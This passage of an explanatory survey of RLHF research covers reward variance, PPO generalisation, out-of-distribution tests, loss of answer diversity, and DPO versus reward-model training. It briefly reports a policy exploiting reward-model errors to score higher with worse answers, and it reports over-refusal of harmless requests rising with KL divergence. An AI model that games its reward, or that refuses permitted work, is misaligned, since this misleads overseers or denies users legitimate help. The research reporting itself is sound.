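Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this case. It would not help a reward model that scores fluent answers several points above gibberish but separates two fluent answers by 0.01, because a trained policy writes almost no gibberish. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so that differences in scale would not affect the results.

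In their main experiment, the researchers used ArmoRM as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on its judgements, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset called UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate but unhelpful reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of these reward models.

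| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

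Each reward model was then used to train a copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The squeezed reward model raised ArmoRM's score, the measure of true quality, much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model raised that score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

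After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because the team tested only a handful of reward models and had built one of them to be accurate but slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The team trained its policies with RLOO and GRPO rather than PPO, but the argument concerns the gradient of the objective that all three share.

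Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it does not have this problem. The squeezed reward model would pick the same answers as ArmoRM. A developer who tests a reward model only by best-of-n, or by its accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, could therefore miss that it trains a policy slowly.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. If a policy corrects errors only 1% of the time, the variance in the example falls from 0.24 to about 0.01 with the same reward model. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, and none gave the best results for every policy.

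Larger policies can also benefit less from the same reward model. Hou and colleagues used a reward model with 32 billion parameters to train policies of different sizes. The average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. They suggest that inaccurate scores may explain this, but a larger policy also starts out better and has less room to improve.

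This pattern does not always hold. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. A judge model picked the better of two newly generated stories instead of scoring them, and training made the policy favour stories like the winner. When the judge had 4 billion parameters and gave only its verdict, larger policies achieved better results.

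With a judge of the same size that reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy, at 8 billion parameters, reached the highest peak. It did so at about step 130 and then declined, while the two smallest policies were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460.

The reasoning judges were also more accurate on fixed pairs of human-written stories, yet the judges that gave only verdicts trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. A larger model, not people, judged the policies' stories. It also gave only verdicts, which may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the policy trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of them, too few to show a clear difference.

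### How changes reach questions outside the training

PPO changes the answer about the orchid because every prompt runs through the same network. The formula for π* treats each prompt separately, and the objective includes only the prompts used in training. If developers could set the probabilities for every prompt independently, PPO would leave the orchid answer unchanged.

Suppose the log-odds of correcting a user's error are −0.41 + w · h, where h is a pair of numbers inside the network that summarises the conversation, and w is a pair of weights shared by all conversations. The weights start at zero, so the policy initially corrects 40% of errors, whatever the conversation. One training step on a conversation about a battle then adds 0.5 times that conversation's h to the weights.

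| Error | Used in training? | h | Change in log-odds | Corrections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date of a battle | Yes | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 52% |
| The date of a treaty | No | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 50% |
| A line of a program | No | (0, 1) | 0 | 40% |

The treaty conversation gains most of the benefit because its summary resembles the one for the battle. The programming conversation gains nothing. A full network has billions of shared parameters, but the same rule holds approximately for a small step:

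change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · A · [ ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′) ].

Here y is the answer used in training, A is its advantage and η is the step size. The product in brackets is large if the same changes to the parameters would make both answers more probable. If the product is negative, making one answer more probable makes the other less probable. Training on some prompts can therefore improve or worsen answers to others, which is how training on customers' prompts could lower InstructGPT's scores in translation.

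Neither the reward model nor the KL penalty acts on these other prompts. If the network represents two situations similarly but they need different responses, training on one can teach the wrong behaviour for the other, with no score to correct it.

The improvement carries over to new questions of a familiar kind. Razin and colleagues used 80% of the UltraFeedback training prompts for their reward models and the rest to train the policy. They tested the policy on a further set of prompts used for neither. The gains were almost as large on these as on the policy's own training prompts, even after six passes through the latter. All three sets came from the same collection, so the test prompts were similar in kind to the training prompts.

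### Separating the reward model's contribution from the policy's

Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, is one way to test the reward model separately, because the policy's parameters stay fixed. If it improves answers to new questions, the reward model must be scoring better answers higher even where nobody rated any.

Hou and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling with PPO on four sets of reasoning problems. As n increased, the gains from best-of-n grew much larger than those from PPO trained with the same number of samples per prompt. The reward model could therefore identify good answers that the trained policy had not learned to give on its first attempt. Replacing PPO with GRPO made little difference to the final scores.

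Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) report a similar limit in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their policy trained with reinforcement learning performed only about as well as picking the best of five answers from the SFT model. The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained policy, since best-of-n allows several attempts at each test question.

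Another way to separate the two is to keep the reward model fixed and give PPO more prompts. The policy is then scored on a wider range of questions, with no new human judgements. Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout training, while results on most reasoning tests improved quickly and then levelled off.

Shen and colleagues added 5 million prompts to an original million and saw no improvement. About 90% of the policy's answers to the new prompts scored higher than the reference answers. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the reference answers and had scored higher because the policy exploited the reward model's errors.

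The team then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which were harder for the policy and less open to this kind of exploitation. Adding these to the original million prompts raised the larger model's average from 34.0 to 35.1 on a difficult set of tests. Training on coding and mathematics first raised it to 35.4. The smaller model did worse with 20% or 50% of the new prompts than with 10%.

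Shen and colleagues also found a problem that more prompts cannot fix. Their reward model gave clearly different scores to very different answers, but it often missed small differences unless it had a known correct answer to compare the answers with.

A research blog post on code generation tries to separate the reward model's contribution from PPO's more directly. It concludes that both generalise, and that a varied set of PPO prompts passes the reward model's generalisation on to the policy. The post is weak evidence because it is informal and covers only one kind of task, but its conclusion fits the way PPO works, since the reward model affects the policy only through the answers it scores. The conclusion is also compatible with the ByteDance result, because 5 million extra prompts help only if they add variety and the reward model can judge the answers to them.

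## Does the training hold up on unfamiliar kinds of question?

Models trained with PPO usually beat SFT models on kinds of question absent from both models' training. In some tests the lead grows as the questions become less familiar, and in others it stays about the same. Much of the advantage seems to come from the reward model, which can score some unfamiliar answers nearly as accurately as familiar ones. PPO also makes a model's answers to the same question more alike.

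A test question is out-of-distribution if it differs in kind from the questions used in training. InstructGPT's new customers mostly asked for familiar kinds of things, so their requests were a mild test. Other researchers have tested models on material that differs more from the training data, with new kinds of text, more complicated instructions, unfamiliar harmful requests, other languages and harder problems.

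### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues trained their models on Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. They had about 123,000 such posts and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. On new Reddit posts, raters preferred the summary from a PPO model with 1.3 billion parameters to the one by the post's writer 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large.

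The team then had the models summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. Models trained on Reddit write much shorter summaries than models trained on news, which makes direct comparisons hard to interpret, so raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 instead. The models in the table all have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average mark |
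|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, shown some good summaries | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| PPO with Reddit comparisons | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written summaries in the dataset | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Reddit summaries did not improve the model's news summaries, which scored slightly below those of the pretrained model. The model trained by PPO with human comparisons of Reddit summaries scored 0.84 higher than the SFT model on news, and nearly matched a model trained on news.

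Some of that gain is due to length. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that an extra 100 characters was associated with a mark 0.38 higher for the Reddit SFT model and 0.87 higher for the PPO model. The PPO summaries were 48 characters longer on average, which would account for between a fifth and a half of the difference. The high mark for the article's first three sentences also suggests that raters cared a lot about how much of the article a summary covered.

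The reward model generalised well to pairs of news summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%). The 1.3-billion-parameter version agreed with raters 62.4% of the time.

This experiment shows that the whole procedure transfers better than imitation but, like InstructGPT's comparison with SFT, it doesn't isolate the effect of PPO. The PPO model drew on 65,000 extra human judgements, and the team could not afford to collect enough high-quality written examples to give the imitation model a matching amount of data.

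### From simple instructions to multi-step ones

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tried to separate the stages. They compared three ways of using Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters:

- an SFT model;
- a PPO model that started from the SFT model, with β at 0.05;
- best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks from 16 answers by the SFT model.

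The summarisation experiments used the Reddit data of Stiennon and colleagues for training and news articles as the unfamiliar test. The instruction experiments tested existing models from the AlpacaFarm project on three sets of instructions. The familiar set came from the same automatic procedure as the training instructions. AlpacaEval, a moderately unfamiliar set, draws on several public collections of instructions and dialogue. The third set, Sequential Instructions, contains tasks with several connected steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining why each belongs there.

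GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and the team recorded how often the model's answer won. They also calculated the generalisation gap, which is the win rate on the familiar test minus the win rate on the unfamiliar one.

| Unfamiliar test | Win rates, highest first | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Best-of-16, PPO, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | PPO, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
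| Sequential Instructions | PPO, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for PPO than for SFT |

PPO beat SFT on every test, familiar or not, but its lead held up clearly better only on the multi-step instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest this could explain why RLHF models do so well with real users, whose requests often differ a lot from the training data.

The generalisation gap can be misleading. If one model's win rate falls from 50% to 40% and another's from 12% to 6%, the second has the smaller gap but has lost half its wins. The team therefore also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with each other. By this measure, PPO's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions, even though the two models had equal gaps. Best-of-16 improved by a similar amount.

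GPT-4's verdicts are another reason for doubt. To check them, the researchers had two people judge the summaries of 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles.

| Wins against the reference summary | PPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, GPT-4's verdict | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit posts, people's verdict | 48% | 40% |
| News articles, GPT-4's verdict | 24% | 8% |
| News articles, people's verdict | 30% | 30% |

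GPT-4 favoured PPO on news by 24% to 8%, but people saw no difference. The sample is tiny, as those percentages represent six and two articles out of 25. On a much larger set of existing human comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with raters about as often as raters agreed with one another. The human ratings that Stiennon and colleagues collected also favoured PPO on news. PPO probably has an advantage there, but GPT-4's win rates are a poor guide to its size.

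Kirk and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with OPT, another family of Meta models, in five sizes up to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data by length of post, by sentiment and by forum, trained on one part and tested on the other. For the forum split, they trained on posts about relationships and tested on all other subjects. A separate reward model scored the results. At the largest size, best-of-n again scored highest on unfamiliar posts, followed by PPO and then SFT. PPO's gap between familiar and unfamiliar posts also shrank as models grew, so small experiments may understate how well large PPO models cope with unfamiliar questions.

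### How much comes from the reward model?

Best-of-16 draws 16 summaries from the unchanged SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so its gain over SFT on news summaries must have come from the reward model. It also beat PPO, so PPO had achieved only part of the gain possible with that reward model.

Kirk and colleagues infer that the fall in quality on news came from the SFT model, because best-of-16 and SFT had equal generalisation gaps, and errors by the reward model would have made best-of-16 fall further. The reward model's accuracy supports this. It predicted 75.8% of raters' choices on Reddit and 71.6% on news, but people also agree with one another less about news summaries, so the reward model may not have become any worse at judging them.

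On instructions, PPO beat best-of-16, so there the training added something that choosing among 16 answers could not. The team did not investigate why. One possible reason is that best-of-16 can change the model's behaviour only slightly. The KL divergence between best-of-n and the model it samples from is about

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.8 for 16 answers and only 5.2 for 512. The final 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model of Stiennon and colleagues had a divergence of 14. If the SFT model seldom completes every step of a request, 16 attempts may not contain one good answer, while PPO can make such answers common. A greater divergence doesn't guarantee better answers, however. Stiennon and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n summaries with the same average reward were of similar quality to human judges, although PPO had moved further from the SFT model to get there.

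Kirk and colleagues mention two untested explanations for PPO's advantage over SFT. One is that PPO, unlike SFT, trains the model on its own text. The other is that SFT may teach the model to make things up, because it trains the model to state whatever the example states, even if nothing in the model's pretraining supports it. PPO reinforces only answers that the model itself produced.

### Unfamiliar harmful requests

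A later experiment shows a much larger difference between PPO and best-of-16. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) used the same LLaMA model and instruction tests, but added comparisons about harmful requests to the training data. It then tested the methods on two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The table shows how often each method gave a harmful answer, as judged by a much larger Llama model. That model's safety judgements matched people's 98% of the time.

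| Harmful prompts | SFT | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training prompts | 19.5% | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| BeaverTails | 58.1% | 45.3% | 17.9% |
| DataAdvisor | 91.3% | 73.9% | 2.0% |

The comparison with SFT is unfair because the SFT model had trained on ordinary instructions only. Best-of-16 is a more informative comparison because it used the same reward model as PPO. On DataAdvisor, the SFT model answered safely less than 9% of the time. If that rate were the same for every prompt, 16 attempts would include at least one safe answer for 77% of prompts, yet best-of-16 gave a harmful answer to 74% of prompts. Either the safe answers were concentrated on a few prompts, or the reward model often failed to pick them.

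The PPO policy was trained on harmful prompts, and its tendency to refuse them carried over to the new collections through its parameters. It could therefore refuse without a reward model to detect the danger when a question was asked. In this case, training the policy extended the raters' judgements much further than using the reward model to choose answers.

A tendency to refuse can also spread to harmless requests. Janiak and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that. With this limit, the PPO model wrongly refused at most about 5% of harmless requests.

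The team also judged accuracy separately, and PPO's held up no better than SFT's. The share of PPO answers that matched or beat the reference answer on factual quality fell by 19 points from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval, while SFT's share fell by 14. On multi-step instructions, PPO's share fell by 2 points and SFT's rose by 2. The advantage that Kirk and colleagues found on such instructions may therefore have come from qualities other than accuracy, such as completeness or style, though the two teams also used different models and judges.

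### Other languages and harder problems

A reward model can work in a language for which it has no human judgements. In *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues trained reward models on preferences in one language and used them to align models that wrote in another. They tested this on summarisation and open-ended dialogue. People preferred the resulting models to unaligned ones in up to about 70% of cases, and a reward model trained on a different language sometimes worked better than one trained on the same language.

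This fits the account of reward models as weights on features learned in pretraining. If a multilingual model represents a clear summary in much the same way in German and Spanish, a preference for clarity learned in one language will apply in the other. This transfer should work less well for qualities that depend on the language, such as the right level of politeness.

People may be unable to judge answers to the hardest problems at all, so it matters whether training on easy problems carries over to hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with human supervision of each solution step, using only the easier problems (levels 1 to 3 of 5) in a public mathematics collection. They then used the reward models to score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5, either to choose among many attempts or as the reward for reinforcement learning.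 A 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning solved 34% of a test set that covered all levels. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% when the reward model could choose from 1,024 attempts.

The judgements may have transferred because checking a step is often no harder in a long solution than in a short one. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, since an essay on a difficult subject cannot always be divided into steps that a judge of easy essays would recognise as right or wrong.

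### Answers become more alike

PPO makes high-scoring answers more common and others rarer, so it should reduce variety. Kirk and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. One measure counts distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length. The other uses a separate network to represent each summary's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculates how much the lists differ. The table gives both measures for the OPT models with 6.7 billion parameters, first for summaries of the same post and then for one summary each of many posts.

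| Measure | SFT, same post | PPO, same post | SFT, different posts | PPO, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The PPO model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. A user who wants one good summary loses little if all 16 summaries of a post are alike. The similarity matters more for stories, brainstorming and other tasks where people want alternatives.

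In the LLaMA models, PPO also slightly reduced the variety between summaries of different posts, pulling the model towards a common style whatever the input. Best-of-16 did not cause this loss by these two measures, so the reward model alone cannot explain it, and the PPO training probably does. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference for LLaMA.

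Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients (β) from 0.01 to 1, and higher values made the summaries even less varied and generally worse. This is surprising because, according to the formula for the optimal policy, a higher β should bring answers closer to the SFT model's. The problem may be how PPO approached that policy, rather than the objective itself.

Less variety among all answers can still mean more variety among useful ones. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked models to write any program that accepted a given kind of input, for 108 kinds. They ran each program, threw out those that crashed or returned nothing, and treated two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs. Their basic measure is

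effective diversity = number of different working programs / number of programs written.

Shypula and colleagues found that models trained on preferences produced a larger number of distinct working programs than SFT or pretrained models, although their working programs were less varied as a group. For example, if one model writes 100 programs, of which 30 work and 27 of those are distinct, its effective diversity (the share of all its programs that are both working and distinct) is 0.27. If another writes 100, of which 80 work and 48 of those are distinct, it repeats itself more, but its effective diversity is 0.48. Preference-trained models also had greater effective diversity on 100 story prompts, where another language model judged quality and similarity.

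These results complicate Kirk and colleagues' finding but don't overturn it. Shypula and colleagues compared finished public models, some of which differed in training data as well as algorithm. One of their PPO models, Tülu 3, used PPO to train on questions with checkable answers. Their standard of quality was also low, requiring only a working program, so a model whose programs seldom crash gains a lot on this measure.

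Losing variety can be more serious for opinions, since several answers may be reasonable. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. They left all questions about work and family out of the training to see whether the preference would spread to new topics.

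The effect of the training carried over almost completely to unfamiliar questions. The models favoured the trained side about as strongly on work and family as on the topics used in training, and they also favoured it when answering in their own words. This happened with both SFT and RLHF. The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. When they failed, they had usually lost the ability to recognise which answer expressed the requested view, and only a small share of failures were outright refusals. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the ability while mostly preserving the new default.

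In these experiments, a weaker KL penalty made the loss worse, as the formula predicts. Dierking and colleagues calculated the objective exactly over the listed answers instead of estimating it from samples, which may be why their result is closer to the theory than that of Kirk and colleagues. They trained on deliberately one-sided data, so the size of the effect does not apply to ordinary chatbots. But the experiments show that a preference learned on some topics can change a model's answers on others, and that this spread can make the model less able to serve people who disagree.

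### Does supervised training only memorise?

In 2025 a broader dispute began over whether reinforcement learning inherently generalises better than SFT. Chu and colleagues took one side in a paper titled *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of their tests was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. SFT models did well under the old rule but often failed under the new one, while models further trained with reinforcement learning handled the change better.

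Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and traced it to the training prompts. The rule about face cards had been the same in every training example, so the model could ignore it. To check this, the team stated a new rule but marked the answers by the old one. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 68%, close to its usual 71%, which showed that it was still applying the old rule and ignoring the new one.

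The team then tried two changes to the SFT data. One varied the face-card rule from example to example, and the other replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The table shows the Llama model's success rates.

| Training | Familiar rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
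| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT on both | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

The model learned to follow a new instruction when trained on varied rules, but hardly improved with larger numbers. Training on worked reasoning helped with both. With the two combined, SFT beat reinforcement learning on every test except the one with five cards. It also did so on every variation of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

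This is good evidence that SFT does not have to memorise. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because some of what SFT passed on came from reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning consisted of correct solutions from another model, which the team had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline was also poor in places, with the Llama model solving only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles. The team also chose the best version of each model by its average score on the same tests used for the reported results.

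All of these results involve checkable answers, which Lin and colleagues rewarded using GRPO, whereas Stiennon, Kirk, Janiak and their colleagues used PPO to train models on learned preferences. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about how human judgements extend to new questions. The main fault Lin and colleagues found was a single fixed prompt, which is less likely in chatbot training because the examples cover many different requests. Such a prompt cannot easily explain why PPO beat SFT in Kirk and colleagues' experiments.

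### Does training on a model's own answers prevent forgetting?

A model that learns a new task can lose some of its ability at others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), as summarised by Lin and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning causes less of this forgetting than SFT. The study's explanation is that on-policy training tends to find solutions close to what the model already does.

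Suppose a question has two equally good answers, one that the model gives 20% of the time and another that it gives 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning mostly samples the first and reinforces it. If the written example is the second, SFT trains the model towards that instead. Making the first answer certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6, while making the second certain requires about 6.9. The larger change is more likely to disturb the model's answers to other questions.

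The evidence in *RL's Razor* again comes from tasks where success can be checked. InstructGPT, which was trained on preferences, is a counterexample. Its plain PPO training was on-policy and had a KL penalty, but it led to a larger alignment tax than SFT on three of the four tests compared earlier.

Staying close to the original model doesn't fully explain good generalisation either. Lin and colleagues added penalties during SFT to keep the model near its starting point. When the model trained on bare answers, the penalties improved its response to new instructions, but less than varying the prompts did. They also sometimes slightly reduced its success on familiar and harder problems.

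## Why not train on the human comparisons directly?

Developers can train a policy directly on raters' comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs much less computation than PPO and often does nearly as well. Training on fresh answers scored by a reward model still tends to give better results, even though it uses no extra human judgements. A plausible explanation exists, but most of the evidence for it comes from one set of experiments.

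The advantage is puzzling because a reward model learns what raters prefer only from their comparisons. The data processing inequality, a rule of information theory, implies that turning the comparisons into a reward model can lose information about the raters' preferences but cannot add any. New answers from the policy add none either, since no person judges them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, therefore asked what training a reward model first achieves.

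### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x). PPO takes the reward as given and looks for the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

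r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is far too expensive to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two of them. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ).

An answer's implicit reward is β · log(π / π_ref). It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable.

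In the earlier example, a user states a wrong date, the reference model corrects the error 40% of the time, and β is 0.5. If 73% of raters prefer the correction, a reward model would fit this by scoring the correction 1 point above agreement, and the best policy for that gap corrects 83% of errors. DPO reaches the same policy without a separate reward model. At 83%, the implicit reward is 0.5 × ln(0.83/0.4), or 0.37, for the correction and 0.5 × ln(0.17/0.6), or −0.63, for agreement. The gap is again 1 point, which matches the raters' 73%.

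Each DPO update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. As in training a reward model, the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have the most effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. In the example of four networks with 7 billion parameters each, that halves the memory for weights to 28 gigabytes. DPO also doesn't require the policy to generate answers during training.

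In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. When the same models summarised news articles, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

These tests may have understated how well PPO can perform. For dialogue, the team used a public model that someone else had trained with PPO, and found no setting at which it beat a pretrained model without that training. The team also noted that it had barely tuned DPO, so the tests may have understated DPO's performance too.

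### When the two methods should agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that training through a reward model and training directly on the comparisons produce the same policy, regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover. They assume that each stage of training finds the exact optimum, and that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scoring rules. A policy scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. For the version with a reference model, which covers DPO, they also assume that the network can represent the best possible policy.

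Both methods fit the scoring rule that makes the raters' choices most probable. If they choose from the same set of rules, they produce the same one, and reinforcement learning then only converts it into the policy that DPO would have found directly. Normal practice comes close to meeting this condition, because engineers usually build the reward model from the same kind of network as the policy.

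Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy PPO could find also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO could not find some of the policies that minimise it. In their example, the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The only comparison ranks the first answer above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, even if the policy now gives the third answer 90% of the time. PPO's best policy never gives the third answer, because its formula multiplies by the reference model's probability for that answer, which is zero.

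The example depends on that exact zero, which real language models do not produce. If the third answer had even a tiny probability, a reward model that wrongly gave it a very high score could lead PPO to the same bad policy. In practice, the methods differ because PPO samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty acts on whatever the policy has started to write, while DPO's loss covers only the stored answers. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 although the comparisons did not cover it, while PPO kept such answers rare.

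Another criticism of DPO applies equally to PPO. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove that losses like DPO's cannot improve a policy where the reference model is poor without making it worse where the reference model is already ideal. Suppose the ideal is to mirror people's preferences, 73% of raters prefer corrections, and the reference model already corrects 73% of errors. With β at 1, DPO would still raise the rate to 88%. PPO's target would also be 88%, because the two methods have the same optimum.

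### The same comparisons with and without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues tested the predicted equivalence on Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, using the Reddit posts from the work of Stiennon and colleagues and about 93,000 of the human comparisons. In the offline arm, they trained the SFT model with DPO on the human comparisons. The online arm had more steps:

1. They trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model.
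2. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post.
3. The reward model ranked the summaries, and the top and bottom ones became a new comparison.
4. They trained the policy with DPO on these new comparisons, using the same settings as in the offline arm.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used only a fraction of the human comparisons. Both policies took the same number of training steps. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the human comparisons did.

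Both arms used DPO, so the result is evidence about reward models and fresh answers, not about PPO's clipping, value model or update rule. The answers were less fresh than PPO's, because the policy generated them all in one batch before training began.

### Explanations that do not account for the gap

Answers from the current policy may be more useful to train on, as Tang and colleagues (2024) concluded after ruling out other explanations. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on these answers come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. In theory, one could calculate the best policy for that reward model without sampling, so fresh answers are not logically necessary. But nobody can do this calculation for a real language model, so fresh answers might still help in practice.

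Other researchers have pointed to regularisation, or how well training keeps the policy near the reference model. DPO does this reliably only when its comparisons cover a wide range of answers. However, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap with online methods in earlier studies, and both arms of the Pythia experiment used the same regulariser.

Online training could also be an easier optimisation problem. Logically redundant data can make a solution easier to find, just as a Sudoku puzzle is easier with more numbers filled in than it needs. To test this, the team added the prompts from the SFT dataset to the online arm, which nearly tripled its training data. The win rate hardly changed, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the original data may already have supplied most of the benefit.

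Reward models may make better use of varied data than policies do, but that cannot be the whole reason online training helps. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, so the team built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o picked the winners. A round of online training still improved the policy after offline DPO.

The last existing explanation is that a separate reward model judges unfamiliar answers better than DPO's implicit reward does. There is good evidence for this. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on one of three sets of comparisons and tested them on others, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the same source as the training set, the two were equally accurate, with the separate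 reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other sources, it was ahead in more than 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues gave a small DPO-trained model two more rounds of training on fresh answers. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when a separate reward model ranked the answers, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

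Swamy and colleagues also found that separate reward models were better at picking the best of many fresh summaries. But their separate models were already more accurate on familiar summaries, where Lin and colleagues had found no difference. Better generalisation therefore explains part of the gap, but it does not explain why two networks with the same starting point and the same data learn to judge differently.

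### Is judging simpler than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good judge is often simpler than a good writer. A judge of summaries has to recognise whether a finished text covers the main points, while a writer has to know, after every few words, which next word can still lead to a good summary. DPO has to learn the writer's skill from the comparisons, because it computes its score for an answer from the probability of each token.

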